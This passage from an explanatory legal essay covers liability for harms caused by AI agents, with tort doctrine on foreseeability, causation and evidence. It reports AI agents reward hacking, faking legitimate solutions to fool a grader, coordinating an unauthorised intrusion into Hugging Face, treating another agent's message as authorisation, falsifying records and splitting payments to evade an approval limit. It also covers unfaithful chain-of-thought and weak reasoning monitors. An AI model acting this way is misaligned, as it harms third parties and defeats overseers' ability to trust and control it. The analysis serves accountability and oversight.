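Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a model that cheats successfully gets the same score as one that does the work. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

Impossible tasks cause particular trouble. Suppose, for example, that a task has no permitted solution, cheating always produces a passing result, and the grader notices half of all cheats.

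| What the grader does | Average score for cheating | Average score for stopping and reporting that the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one point for a pass and nothing for a cheat it notices | 0.5 | 0 |
| Also deducts a point for each cheat it notices | 0 | 0 |
| Also gives half a point for a correct report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0.5 |

With the simplest grader, training favours cheating even though the grader catches half of it. Penalising cheating only makes it score the same as giving up. If the grader rewards giving up, training favours that instead, but then somebody has to know which tasks are impossible, or the model will learn to give up on hard ones.

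Graders sometimes miss cheating. Another model in Forlini's article downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers incorrect but others correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating in this way, which would make future cheating more likely.

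OpenAI's own findings tentatively support him. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for that break-in. Training then reinforced the cheating, which "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. The company now plans to use more graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

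A customer's agent may not behave as badly as a test model. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of test used ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions. That reduction depends on software and instructions outside the model, which an integrator might leave out when it builds its own product on the same model.

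### Agents that influence one another

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened in the five days after the launch.

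An unintended fault in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared system, which became a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they assumed that the grader would also read their records and reject any answer obtained the wrong way, so they began faking a legitimate solution. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers as early reports had suggested. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

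The agents also divided up the work. One agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Another agent hesitated over whether it had authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and in its next reasoning the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here the text came from another agent rather than an outsider.

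Other agents declined to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. More than half of the agents that used it joined the attack, but this alone doesn't show that the board changed their behaviour. Agents stuck on impossible tasks were the most likely to look for help, and they may have been the most likely to cheat anyway. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

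METR had good access, though not complete independence. It took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The volume of material was a more serious limitation. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

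Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another in a two-week study of only six agents. A company that tries out one agent, finds it honest, and then deploys 50 copies that can read one another's work has not tested them as a group.

### What has to be foreseeable

A company whose agent has done something bizarre will usually argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The strength of this argument depends on what was unforeseeable. Courts generally require the risk (a real chance of harm to someone in the claimant's position) and the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the manner in which the harm came about.

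The furniture maker's agent from the earlier example, which split a $40,000 payment into eight to stay under the approval limit, shows the difference:

| | What a court considers | In the furniture maker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Was there a real chance of harm that a reasonable company would have guarded against? | An agent with access to the bank account could lose money |
| Type | Is this the kind of harm that made the conduct careless? | Money goes to the wrong account without a manager's approval |
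| Manner | Usually ignored | Eight payments of $5,000 while the manager was away |

The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded, burning him badly. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but a child playing with a paraffin lamp may obviously get burned. The House of Lords held that it was no defence that a foreseeable injury had happened in an unexpected way.

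There are good reasons to disregard exactly how an accident happened when judging whether it was foreseeable. Any accident becomes unforeseeable if described in enough detail, so a defendant could always avoid liability by adding details. The precaution also tends to be the same however the accident happens. A daily cap on payments to new accounts limits the loss whether the agent misreads a digit, pays an invoice twice or splits one payment into eight.

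But the type of harm has to matter, or one careless act would make a company liable for everything that followed. Suppose the furniture maker carelessly sets no payment cap, and the agent then emails a customer false accusations about a supplier. A cap would not have prevented the email. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

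The outcome then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the type, and judges have not been consistent. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. Anyone could have foreseen a splash, but instead the cover reacted chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because the eruption was a different kind of accident, which nobody at the time could have foreseen. The decision is hard to reconcile completely with *Hughes*, since both victims suffered burns.

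In cases about agents, lawyers for each side will describe the type of harm in the way that helps their client. A victim of the Medicare or Hugging Face break-ins would call it "unauthorised access by an agent in pursuit of its task". A defendant would prefer "a coordinated intrusion by hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated". The victim's version seems closer to *Hughes*, because the number of agents and their coordination are details of how the access happened. But a description can be too broad. A company that knows its agent misreads invoices doesn't necessarily know that it may break into a stranger's computer, and a court would be right to treat these as different types of harm.

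### Whether unpredictability is a defence

There is a reasonable case that this kind of harm is unforeseeable. One of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That person studies dangerous AI behaviour for a living, so a furniture maker can hardly be expected to have predicted the attack. IMDA's working group thought negligence claims might fail because an unexpected loss could be too remote. It left open who should pay when every company has taken the relevant precautions and the agent still causes harm.

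Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply that agents are well known to be unpredictable. They argue that published incidents put companies on notice that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. A company therefore can't argue that one particular action was too strange to foresee, because it accepted the risk of strange actions. They cite *Hughes* and similar cases from several countries. They add that Australian courts treat a risk as foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful, a test that is easy to meet.

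The reply is persuasive for some purposes, but taken literally, it means a company should foresee that an agent might do anything. Every harm would then be foreseeable, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability, and negligence would come close to strict liability. Dog owners know that dogs are unpredictable, yet we would expect different precautions from an owner whose dog had bitten someone than from one whose dog had opened the fridge.

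An agent's general unpredictability gives a company a strong reason to take general precautions, such as narrow permissions, caps enforced in code and a reliable way to switch the agent off. It isn't a similarly strong reason to install a defence against one peculiar trick that nobody has seen before. Blycha and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke it. They are promoting their own technical scheme for doing this, but the conclusion doesn't depend on adopting it.

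This also largely addresses the investigator's surprise. The legal test is whether a reasonable company would have taken a precaution against that type of harm, and a company can take one without foreseeing exactly how the harm would happen. The claimant still has to identify the precaution. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that plaintiffs would probably have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and this is harder while norms of reasonable AI safety are still developing.

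### When a surprise becomes negligence

Courts judge a company by what it should have known when it acted. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after operations on the same day in 1947. The hospital had stored glass containers of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew then that this could happen, so the court held that the hospital was not liable. Lord Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that overlooking the danger in 1954 would be negligent, because a textbook had warned of it in 1951.

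Several such warnings about agents came within a few months in 2026. The PocketOS deletion was public by the end of April. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own involvement five days later. In a notice on 11 August, ASD linked the gym case to risks already identified in its guidance, including specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its user did not want. A company that gave an agent unrestricted access in January can plausibly claim that a break-in surprised it, but that claim would be much harder to defend if the company had given the access in October.

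A published incident can help show that a later accident was negligent only if the two are similar enough for the first to have suggested a precaution. The Hugging Face attack involved experimental models with reduced safeguards, so it's a stronger warning to developers that run such tests than to a shop whose agent answers emails. The PocketOS case applies to almost any business that leaves a powerful access token where an agent can find it. Companies also need a reasonable time to react, perhaps days to switch off a permission and months to rebuild a payment system.

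The defendant's position matters too. A developer should follow research on its own kind of model. A small operator can reasonably rely on its integrator and on official guidance, unless it has ignored a direct warning. Andrew is a borderline case. Most people would not expect a request about a waiting list to end in an intrusion, but he worked in the AI business. His agent had also already got round one of the gym's limits before he asked for more, so the intrusion was less surprising for him than that first workaround.

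A company's private knowledge may count against it before anything is public. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent trying to communicate with others through the shared system on 12 May. By late May an internal team had seen activity on a message board and prohibited internet access. After the shared system failed on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, and the company resumed tests on it even though its agents had already misused it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the failure did not know about the message board or see its significance. That may be true, but courts can combine what different employees knew.

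OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company believes its late-August monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate slightly favors a claimant, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with hindsight, and the earlier version might have missed more. California is already suing OpenAI over its safeguards. Railway's lack of a delay on deletions was a similar gap.

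Companies can also slow the spread of knowledge by treating incidents as routine. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as another case of misbehaviour it had already documented, and that neither the company nor the industry has a standard for reporting such behaviour. But a developer that classifies an incident as a known problem will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the next one.

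People can be liable for harm they didn't intend, even if it was unlikely, when preventing it would have cost little. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf and other ships. The wharf's owner sued and lost in 1961, because the evidence in that case was that nobody could have expected oil on water to burn. The owners of the damaged ships sued separately and won in 1966, because they produced evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real chance of fire, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. Leaving an agent's payment tool without a cap is open to the same criticism once somebody has documented even a few agents exceeding their instructions.

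The wharf owner had a reason not to argue strongly that fire was foreseeable, because its own workers had been welding above the oil. The more obvious the danger, the more careless they would have looked. An operator that sues its integrator over a runaway agent faces a similar difficulty. If it argues that everybody knew agents get around approval limits, the integrator will ask why the operator connected one to its bank account.

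## How can it be proved what went wrong and who caused it?

An operator that sues its integrator over a lost payment has to prove what the agent did and that the loss would probably not have happened if the integrator had taken proper care. The bank's ledger proves neither, and the other evidence is usually spread among several companies, some of which may delete their part within weeks.

### Who holds the records

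*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says an investigator would need logs of all the system's inputs and outputs, documents about how its makers built and configured it, and details of the tools it used. This table lists the main records, who usually holds them, and what each can help prove.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can help prove |
|---|---|---|
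| User's instruction and approvals | User, integrator | Intent: whether a person asked for the harmful act |
| Standing instructions | Integrator | Lack of care: whether a limit existed only as text in the prompt |
| Permissions and access tokens | Operator, account provider | Lack of care: whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Tool calls and their results | Integrator, operator, tool provider | Cause: what the agent read and did, and in what order |
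| Model version and settings | Developer, integrator | Cause: whether a recent change introduced the fault |
| Test results | Developer, integrator | Knowledge: whether the company had already seen this failure |
| Earlier warnings and complaints | Whoever received them | Knowledge, and recklessness if the company carried on regardless |

The furniture maker's ledger shows the same $40,000 payment whether a clerk invented the supplier or a stranger's invoice contained a planted instruction. The clerk's typed request and the text of the invoice would show which happened. Dates also matter, because a test report proves what the integrator knew at release only if it predates the release.

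The victim usually holds the fewest records. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. Services Australia heard about the Medicare break-in after twelve weeks, and after the same delay an ordinary victim might find that the log had been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where an agent can reach users' accounts. Until that is normal, a victim should quickly ask every company in the chain to preserve its records. If a company deletes records after learning of a claim, a court may assume that they would have hurt the company's case.

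### What a log has to contain

A company can log millions of events and still be unable to show whether its agent broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both steps but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an investigator can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

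One missing field can prevent a log from showing whether a rule was followed. If a manager must approve every payment above $5,000 but the log records only the payee, amount and time, investigators can't tell from the log whether any of those payments were approved.

Delegation creates similar gaps. If one agent passes a task to another, which then calls an outside service that returns private data, the log may name only the second agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping records consistent across agents and companies to whoever runs the coordinating software. It also recommends that agent builders log the plans their agents reject.

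The company that keeps the log is often the one the victim wants to sue, so the log should be hard to alter without detection. A hash chain does this by including in each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that if an old entry is changed, the later codes no longer match. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action in advance and making a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Storage and privacy protection are a greater burden, but a company that connects an agent to a bank account will struggle to argue that the delay made proper records impractical. Poor records don't usually cause the loss, however, so they matter mainly because they weaken the company's defence.

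A second log kept by another party is a useful check. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the operator's logs may show how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may show what happened inside the tool. In the PocketOS case, Railway's log could confirm the delete command and the token, but not what the agent had read beforehand.

### Can a court trust a model's written reasoning?

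Many models generate intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can look like a statement of motive. In IMDA's hypothetical case of the assistant that broke into a cloud provider, the chain of thought included a statement that the step was serious enough to need the user's approval, followed by statements that she was asleep and that the class she wanted might soon be full. If this text is accurate, it helps the user, because it suggests that a better-worded instruction would not have stopped the agent.

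A model's written reasoning may not be accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it often leaves out what produced the answer. In tests published in 2025, researchers added a hint suggesting an answer to each question. Models usually gave the suggested answer, even though they would often have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

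Explanations a model gives afterwards have the same weakness. Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described the carrying method taught at school.

Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. A model may not need written steps to answer a quiz question, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. An agent that reconciles 50 invoices probably depends on its written steps, so they are better evidence of how it got a total wrong than of why it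 ignored an approval rule. Ignoring a rule takes no calculation, so the text may never mention the real cause.

Whoever reviews an AI system's reasoning can also misjudge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three OpenAI models judged other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jury had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. On one model's analyses, it matched the human labels 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked as incorrect only four of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect.

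The same study found some evidence that the reasoning was connected to the verdicts. When the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random activity. A poor reader can therefore misjudge reasoning that partly reflects the model's computation. A company that offers such text as evidence should have to defend both the text and the method of reading it.

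A claimant may not get the original text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic's default varied and some of its models returned none. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hedging and changes of course, which a court may need to see.

I would treat an agent's written reasoning as a source of leads. If it mentions a blocked payment, the bank's log should contain one. The reasoning also isn't evidence of what people at the company knew. If it includes "this account belongs to someone else", that doesn't prove any employee knew of the problem, unless an alert sent that sentence to an employee before the payment was made.

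### Long logs, trade secrets and runs that nobody can repeat

Some logs are too long for people to read in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the term "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs. A simple scanner can reliably list every payment above $5,000, but one that uses a language model to search for "suspicious" steps may make the same kind of mistake as Li and colleagues' jury. METR's investigators found their AI helpers often unreliable on the Hugging Face records. Both sides in a lawsuit should therefore be able to check the original text of the passages a scanner selects and a sample of the rest.

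Trade secrecy is a separate obstacle. In 2025, researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let prompt injection by email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public notices leave out details needed to establish how and why the agent complied. An outsider therefore can't fully determine how much of the fault lay with the model and how much with the filters around it. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators redacted logs first and, in serious cases, supervised access to the system. A court can also order a company to disclose documents under confidentiality rules, but the claimant has to know what to request and pay someone to interpret it.

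Investigators can sometimes put an agent back in the same situation and see what it does, which they can't do with a human employee. They need the same model version, settings, tools and complete inputs, and ideally the random seed, a number that fixes the system's random choices. Often they can't get all of these, because the developer has withdrawn the model or the websites the agent used have changed.

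Because a model's responses vary, experts need to rerun a case many times to estimate how likely it is that a particular fault caused the loss. Suppose the integrator left out a check for changed bank details, and the agent pays the wrong account in 120 of 200 reruns without the check and 30 of 200 with it. If the check never causes an error itself, it would have prevented about 90 of the 120 wrong payments, or 75%. A civil claimant normally has to prove only that the omission more likely than not caused the loss, so this result would support the claim.

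If the agent had still paid the wrong account in 80 runs with the check, the figure would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the claim would probably fail. English courts have cautiously used similar reasoning in cases about disease.

### One loss with three contributing faults

Courts usually decide whether a fault caused a loss by asking whether the loss would have happened without the fault (the "but for" test). The fault doesn't have to be the only cause.

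Suppose the furniture maker has $150,000 in the bank and owes $80,000 in wages on Friday. That week, its integrator's agent pays an invoice twice because of a bug, another company's currency tool overpays a foreign supplier, and an outside bookkeeper forgets to set a limit on the agent's advertising budget. Each fault takes $40,000 from the account. The company can't pay the wages on time, which costs it $25,000 in penalties and emergency borrowing.

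The test works well for each missing $40,000, since the second invoice payment would not have happened but for the bug. The $25,000 is harder:

| Faults that occurred | Money left | Can the company pay $80,000 in wages? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | Yes |
| Any one | $110,000 | Yes |
| Any two | $70,000 | No |
| All three | $30,000 | No |

Each of the three businesses can truthfully argue that the company would have failed to pay the wages even if that business had made no mistake. If the court accepted this argument from all three, the company would recover none of the $25,000, although all three were careless. If the account had started with $190,000, the shortfall would have happened only with all three mistakes, so each would have been a "but for" cause.

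For the harder version, English law has an alternative called material contribution to damage. It applies when several parties breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant has to prove only that a party's fault probably made a material contribution. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* gives an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Two waste plants, one with human staff and one using AI, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold.

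Courts have mainly used this principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally, and that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. The furniture maker would still have to show that each business owed it a duty covering this kind of financial loss. If its own staff had forgotten the advertising limit, the court could find contributory negligence and reduce its compensation.

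Material contribution doesn't help when nobody knows which fault contributed to the loss. If a payment goes missing and poor logs leave three possible explanations, only one company may have contributed. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords allowed workers whose employers had each wrongly exposed them to asbestos to claim without proving which exposure caused the cancer, because science could not establish it. English courts have kept that exception narrow, and a gap in a company's records is a much weaker reason for extending it than a gap in scientific knowledge.

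### A trade at 250 times the market price

Some claims depend on what a party knew, a test that is hard to apply when software made the decision. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts that two sets of software had made overnight.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but didn't make the necessary changes to the program, so the program stopped placing new offers. By 19 April few offers remained. As a result, the exchange's software treated two customers who were trading with borrowed Ether as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

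That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, for times when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a normal price. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine argued unilateral mistake, a rule that can undo a contract if one side was mistaken and the other knew. Four of the five judges rejected this. Because the software on both sides was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), they considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he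 meant to take advantage of that. They decided the answer was no, because he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, rather than about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He regarded computers as working for people, and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He would have reversed the trades because the only possible explanation was a major error.

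The judges also disagreed about an email Boonen sent Quoine at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought it proved only what he believed once it was too late to matter, while Mance thought it proved that anybody who looked at the trades would have recognised the error.

### When no programmer considered the act

The majority's approach makes sense for a program that can do only what its author specified, but an agent may choose an action that nobody considered. Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to find cheap timber, and the agent buys 100 pallets from a supplier whose website mistakenly lists a $4,000 pallet at $16. The developer has never heard of the supplier, the integrator wrote only general instructions, and the furniture maker didn't see the price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future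 of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in such a case. If a court requires that a person knew of the mistake, it may find that nobody did, and the furniture maker would keep the timber. IMDA's group worried that companies could escape liability by pointing out that their agent had behaved unexpectedly.

A court could adapt the majority's test, which also covers what the person running the software learned before the contract. It might ask whether the furniture maker knew, or should have known, that its agent exploited pricing errors. Earlier logs or complaints could prove this, but there would be none the first time the agent did it.

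Mance's test is easy to apply to the $16 pallet, because any timber buyer would recognise the mistake. IMDA objects that traders would lose certainty, since the outcome would depend on what a judge considers commercially reasonable. That uncertainty matters more for a 30% discount than for a 250-fold error. For agents, I find Mance's test more workable in extreme cases, because it doesn't depend on finding a human who thought about the transaction. But the court did not adopt it, and the case concerned mistake in contract. Both tests matter less in a negligence claim, since a company can be careless without knowing anything about the particular transaction.

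### Are these difficulties new?

According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce's draft accepted that AI's opacity might make causation hard to prove, but called the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those elsewhere. Some of IMDA's group agreed, because courts already divide blame among several parties and can develop the law case by case. Others thought agents were a special case. Experts can examine ordinary code for a mistake, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, and there is no agreed standard for how much data is enough or how varied it should be.

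The Taskforce's view is persuasive when the missing precaution is outside the model. A claimant can prove that a cap in the payment tool would have limited the loss without explaining why the model generated the wrong account number. The opposite view is stronger when a claimant alleges that the developer trained the model badly, because the claimant then has to identify better training and show that it would have prevented this particular act.

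The two views may differ more over cost than principle. A bank could pay experts to rerun an agent 400 times, but a customer who lost $3,000 could not, even if a court would accept the results. This is a good argument for statutory presumptions that help claimants when the other side holds the evidence.

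## Who must answer for the harm under existing law?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. It has no money of its own and owes no duties, so a court has to decide which human or company answers for what it did. English, American and European Union (EU) law all start from this point but differ on whom a victim can pursue and what the victim must prove. Under all three, it can be hard to recover money that simply went to the wrong place.

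A tribunal in British Columbia applied the shared rule to Air Canada in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce cited the case in its January 2026 draft on AI harms but found no English authority on whether an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

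### England and Wales: contract first, then carelessness

The Taskforce's final statement from July 2026 covers AI that can produce outputs nobody determined in advance, so it would not cover a script that pays the rent on the first of each month. Whittaker notes that it also excludes data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. A claim that an agent breached privacy law by leaking medical records therefore needs separate analysis, as does a case like Michigan's false fraud accusations.

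The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the chain. A contract can make an integrator pay even if it was careful. If the integrator promised the furniture maker fewer than one misdirected payment in 100,000, and the agent misdirected one in 10,000, the integrator broke its promise, however thoroughly it tested the product. But a contract can also cap what the integrator owes. If the cap were one year's fees, say $6,000, the furniture maker would recover at most that much of its $40,000, unless a court found the cap unfair.

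Where no contract applies, the claimant usually has to prove negligence. Slaughter and May explain that if nobody was negligent, whoever suffered the loss generally bears it.

**Users and operators.** The Taskforce thinks people and businesses that use AI carelessly are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a professional such as an accountant who lets an agent pay clients' bills would probably have to investigate the system before using it, understand it well enough, keep clients' data confidential and check the results. Failing to tell clients about the agent could also be a breach of duty.

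These duties are hard to carry out because nobody can fully predict what the agent will do. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Taskforce anticipated in its draft that courts would sometimes accept a limit to how much checking a professional can reasonably do, and at other times conclude that the professional should not have used AI for the job at all. An accountant can't know beforehand which view a judge will take, but the second is more likely if one mistake could empty a client's account.

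The Taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. Its example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI tool could have detected. An accountant who pays bills by hand is less likely to be found negligent, since a careful person can still do that job well.

**Makers of narrow applications.** A company that builds a tool for one job is more exposed to liability because it knows how customers will use it. In the Taskforce's example, the maker of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them and that they would cause harm. The maker of an invoice-reading agent could meet similar conditions, since it can expect the agent to misread some account numbers, and a busy clerk comparing long strings of digits may well miss the error.

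The Taskforce adds that a developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman reply that refusing to issue a fix to avoid taking on a duty is probably worse for the developer. The refusal may itself be a breach if a court finds a duty anyway, and leaving the fault in place makes an accident more likely.

**Developers of general models.** A developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose model, or for uses that someone further down the supply chain failed to test properly. This leaves integrators in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle", where their customers may hold them responsible while the developer's contract protects the developer.

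OpenAI's dots don't fit this division well. A dot is a general-purpose product, but OpenAI advertises it for specific tasks, including bills, refunds and purchases. The main reason for protecting the developer of a general model is that the developer can't foresee how others will use the model. That reason is weak when the developer sells the finished product and suggests the use.

The Taskforce's general rule that companies answer for foreseeable autonomous acts is hardest to apply when an agent does something nobody planned. A defendant might argue that behaviour the system learned for itself broke the chain of causation, as a freak storm can. The Taskforce's draft said it expected courts to be slow to accept this. But A&O Shearman also report that the Taskforce acknowledged that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the law. The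 Taskforce is therefore more confident about how the law applies when an agent misreads an invoice than when a group of agents invents its own plan.

### Why nobody is the agent's employer

An employer can be vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This kind of liability requires a wrong committed by another person. An AI system is not a person, so the Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does.

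This has the odd consequence that automating a job could make a claim harder to prove. If a bookkeeping firm's clerk carelessly deletes a client's records, the client can hold the firm responsible without showing that its managers were at fault. If an AI agent replaces the clerk and makes the same mistake, the client has to prove that the firm itself was careless, perhaps in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, unless the contract provides otherwise.

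Two existing rules narrow the gap. An employer is vicariously liable as usual when a human employee uses an agent carelessly. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to protect its patients, also can't be passed to anyone else. A National Health Service trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya note that the Taskforce added this analysis after its consultation. The analysis helps patients and employees more than customers who lose money, because its examples concern physical safety.

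American courts may have more room to extend the employer rule. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that the rule "could plausibly be extended to AI agents" acting for designers or users. This extension would help a client whose bookkeeper's agent deleted the records, but a court would first have to decide who counts as the employer. The bookkeeper set the task, but the integrator largely decided how the agent would carry it out.

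### California rules out one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it. The defendant may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under this law, the plaintiff still has to prove the other parts of the claim, and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If the furniture maker sued in California over the eight payments of $5,000, the integrator couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided to split the bill. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do so, or that the furniture maker should have limited the total.

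A company can no longer avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent, rather than the company, caused the harm. It can still make an argument about foreseeability, that nobody could reasonably have guarded against what happened, because this concerns the company's own care. The two arguments can sound very similar, since both begin with the agent doing something nobody told it to do.

The new law may not change many results, since an AI system already can't be liable. Its clearest effect is on the division of blame. A defendant can ask a jury to assign a share of the blame to another person or company, but the law doesn't let it shift a share to the software, from which the victim could never collect.

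The law covers anyone who "used" AI, so it applies to individuals as well as companies. It does not make them liable for everything an agent does, but a person whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking could not use the agent's choice of method as an excuse.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts?

The main American dispute over agents in private accounts is about access rather than lost money. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon does not want the assistant in these accounts, even though their users do.

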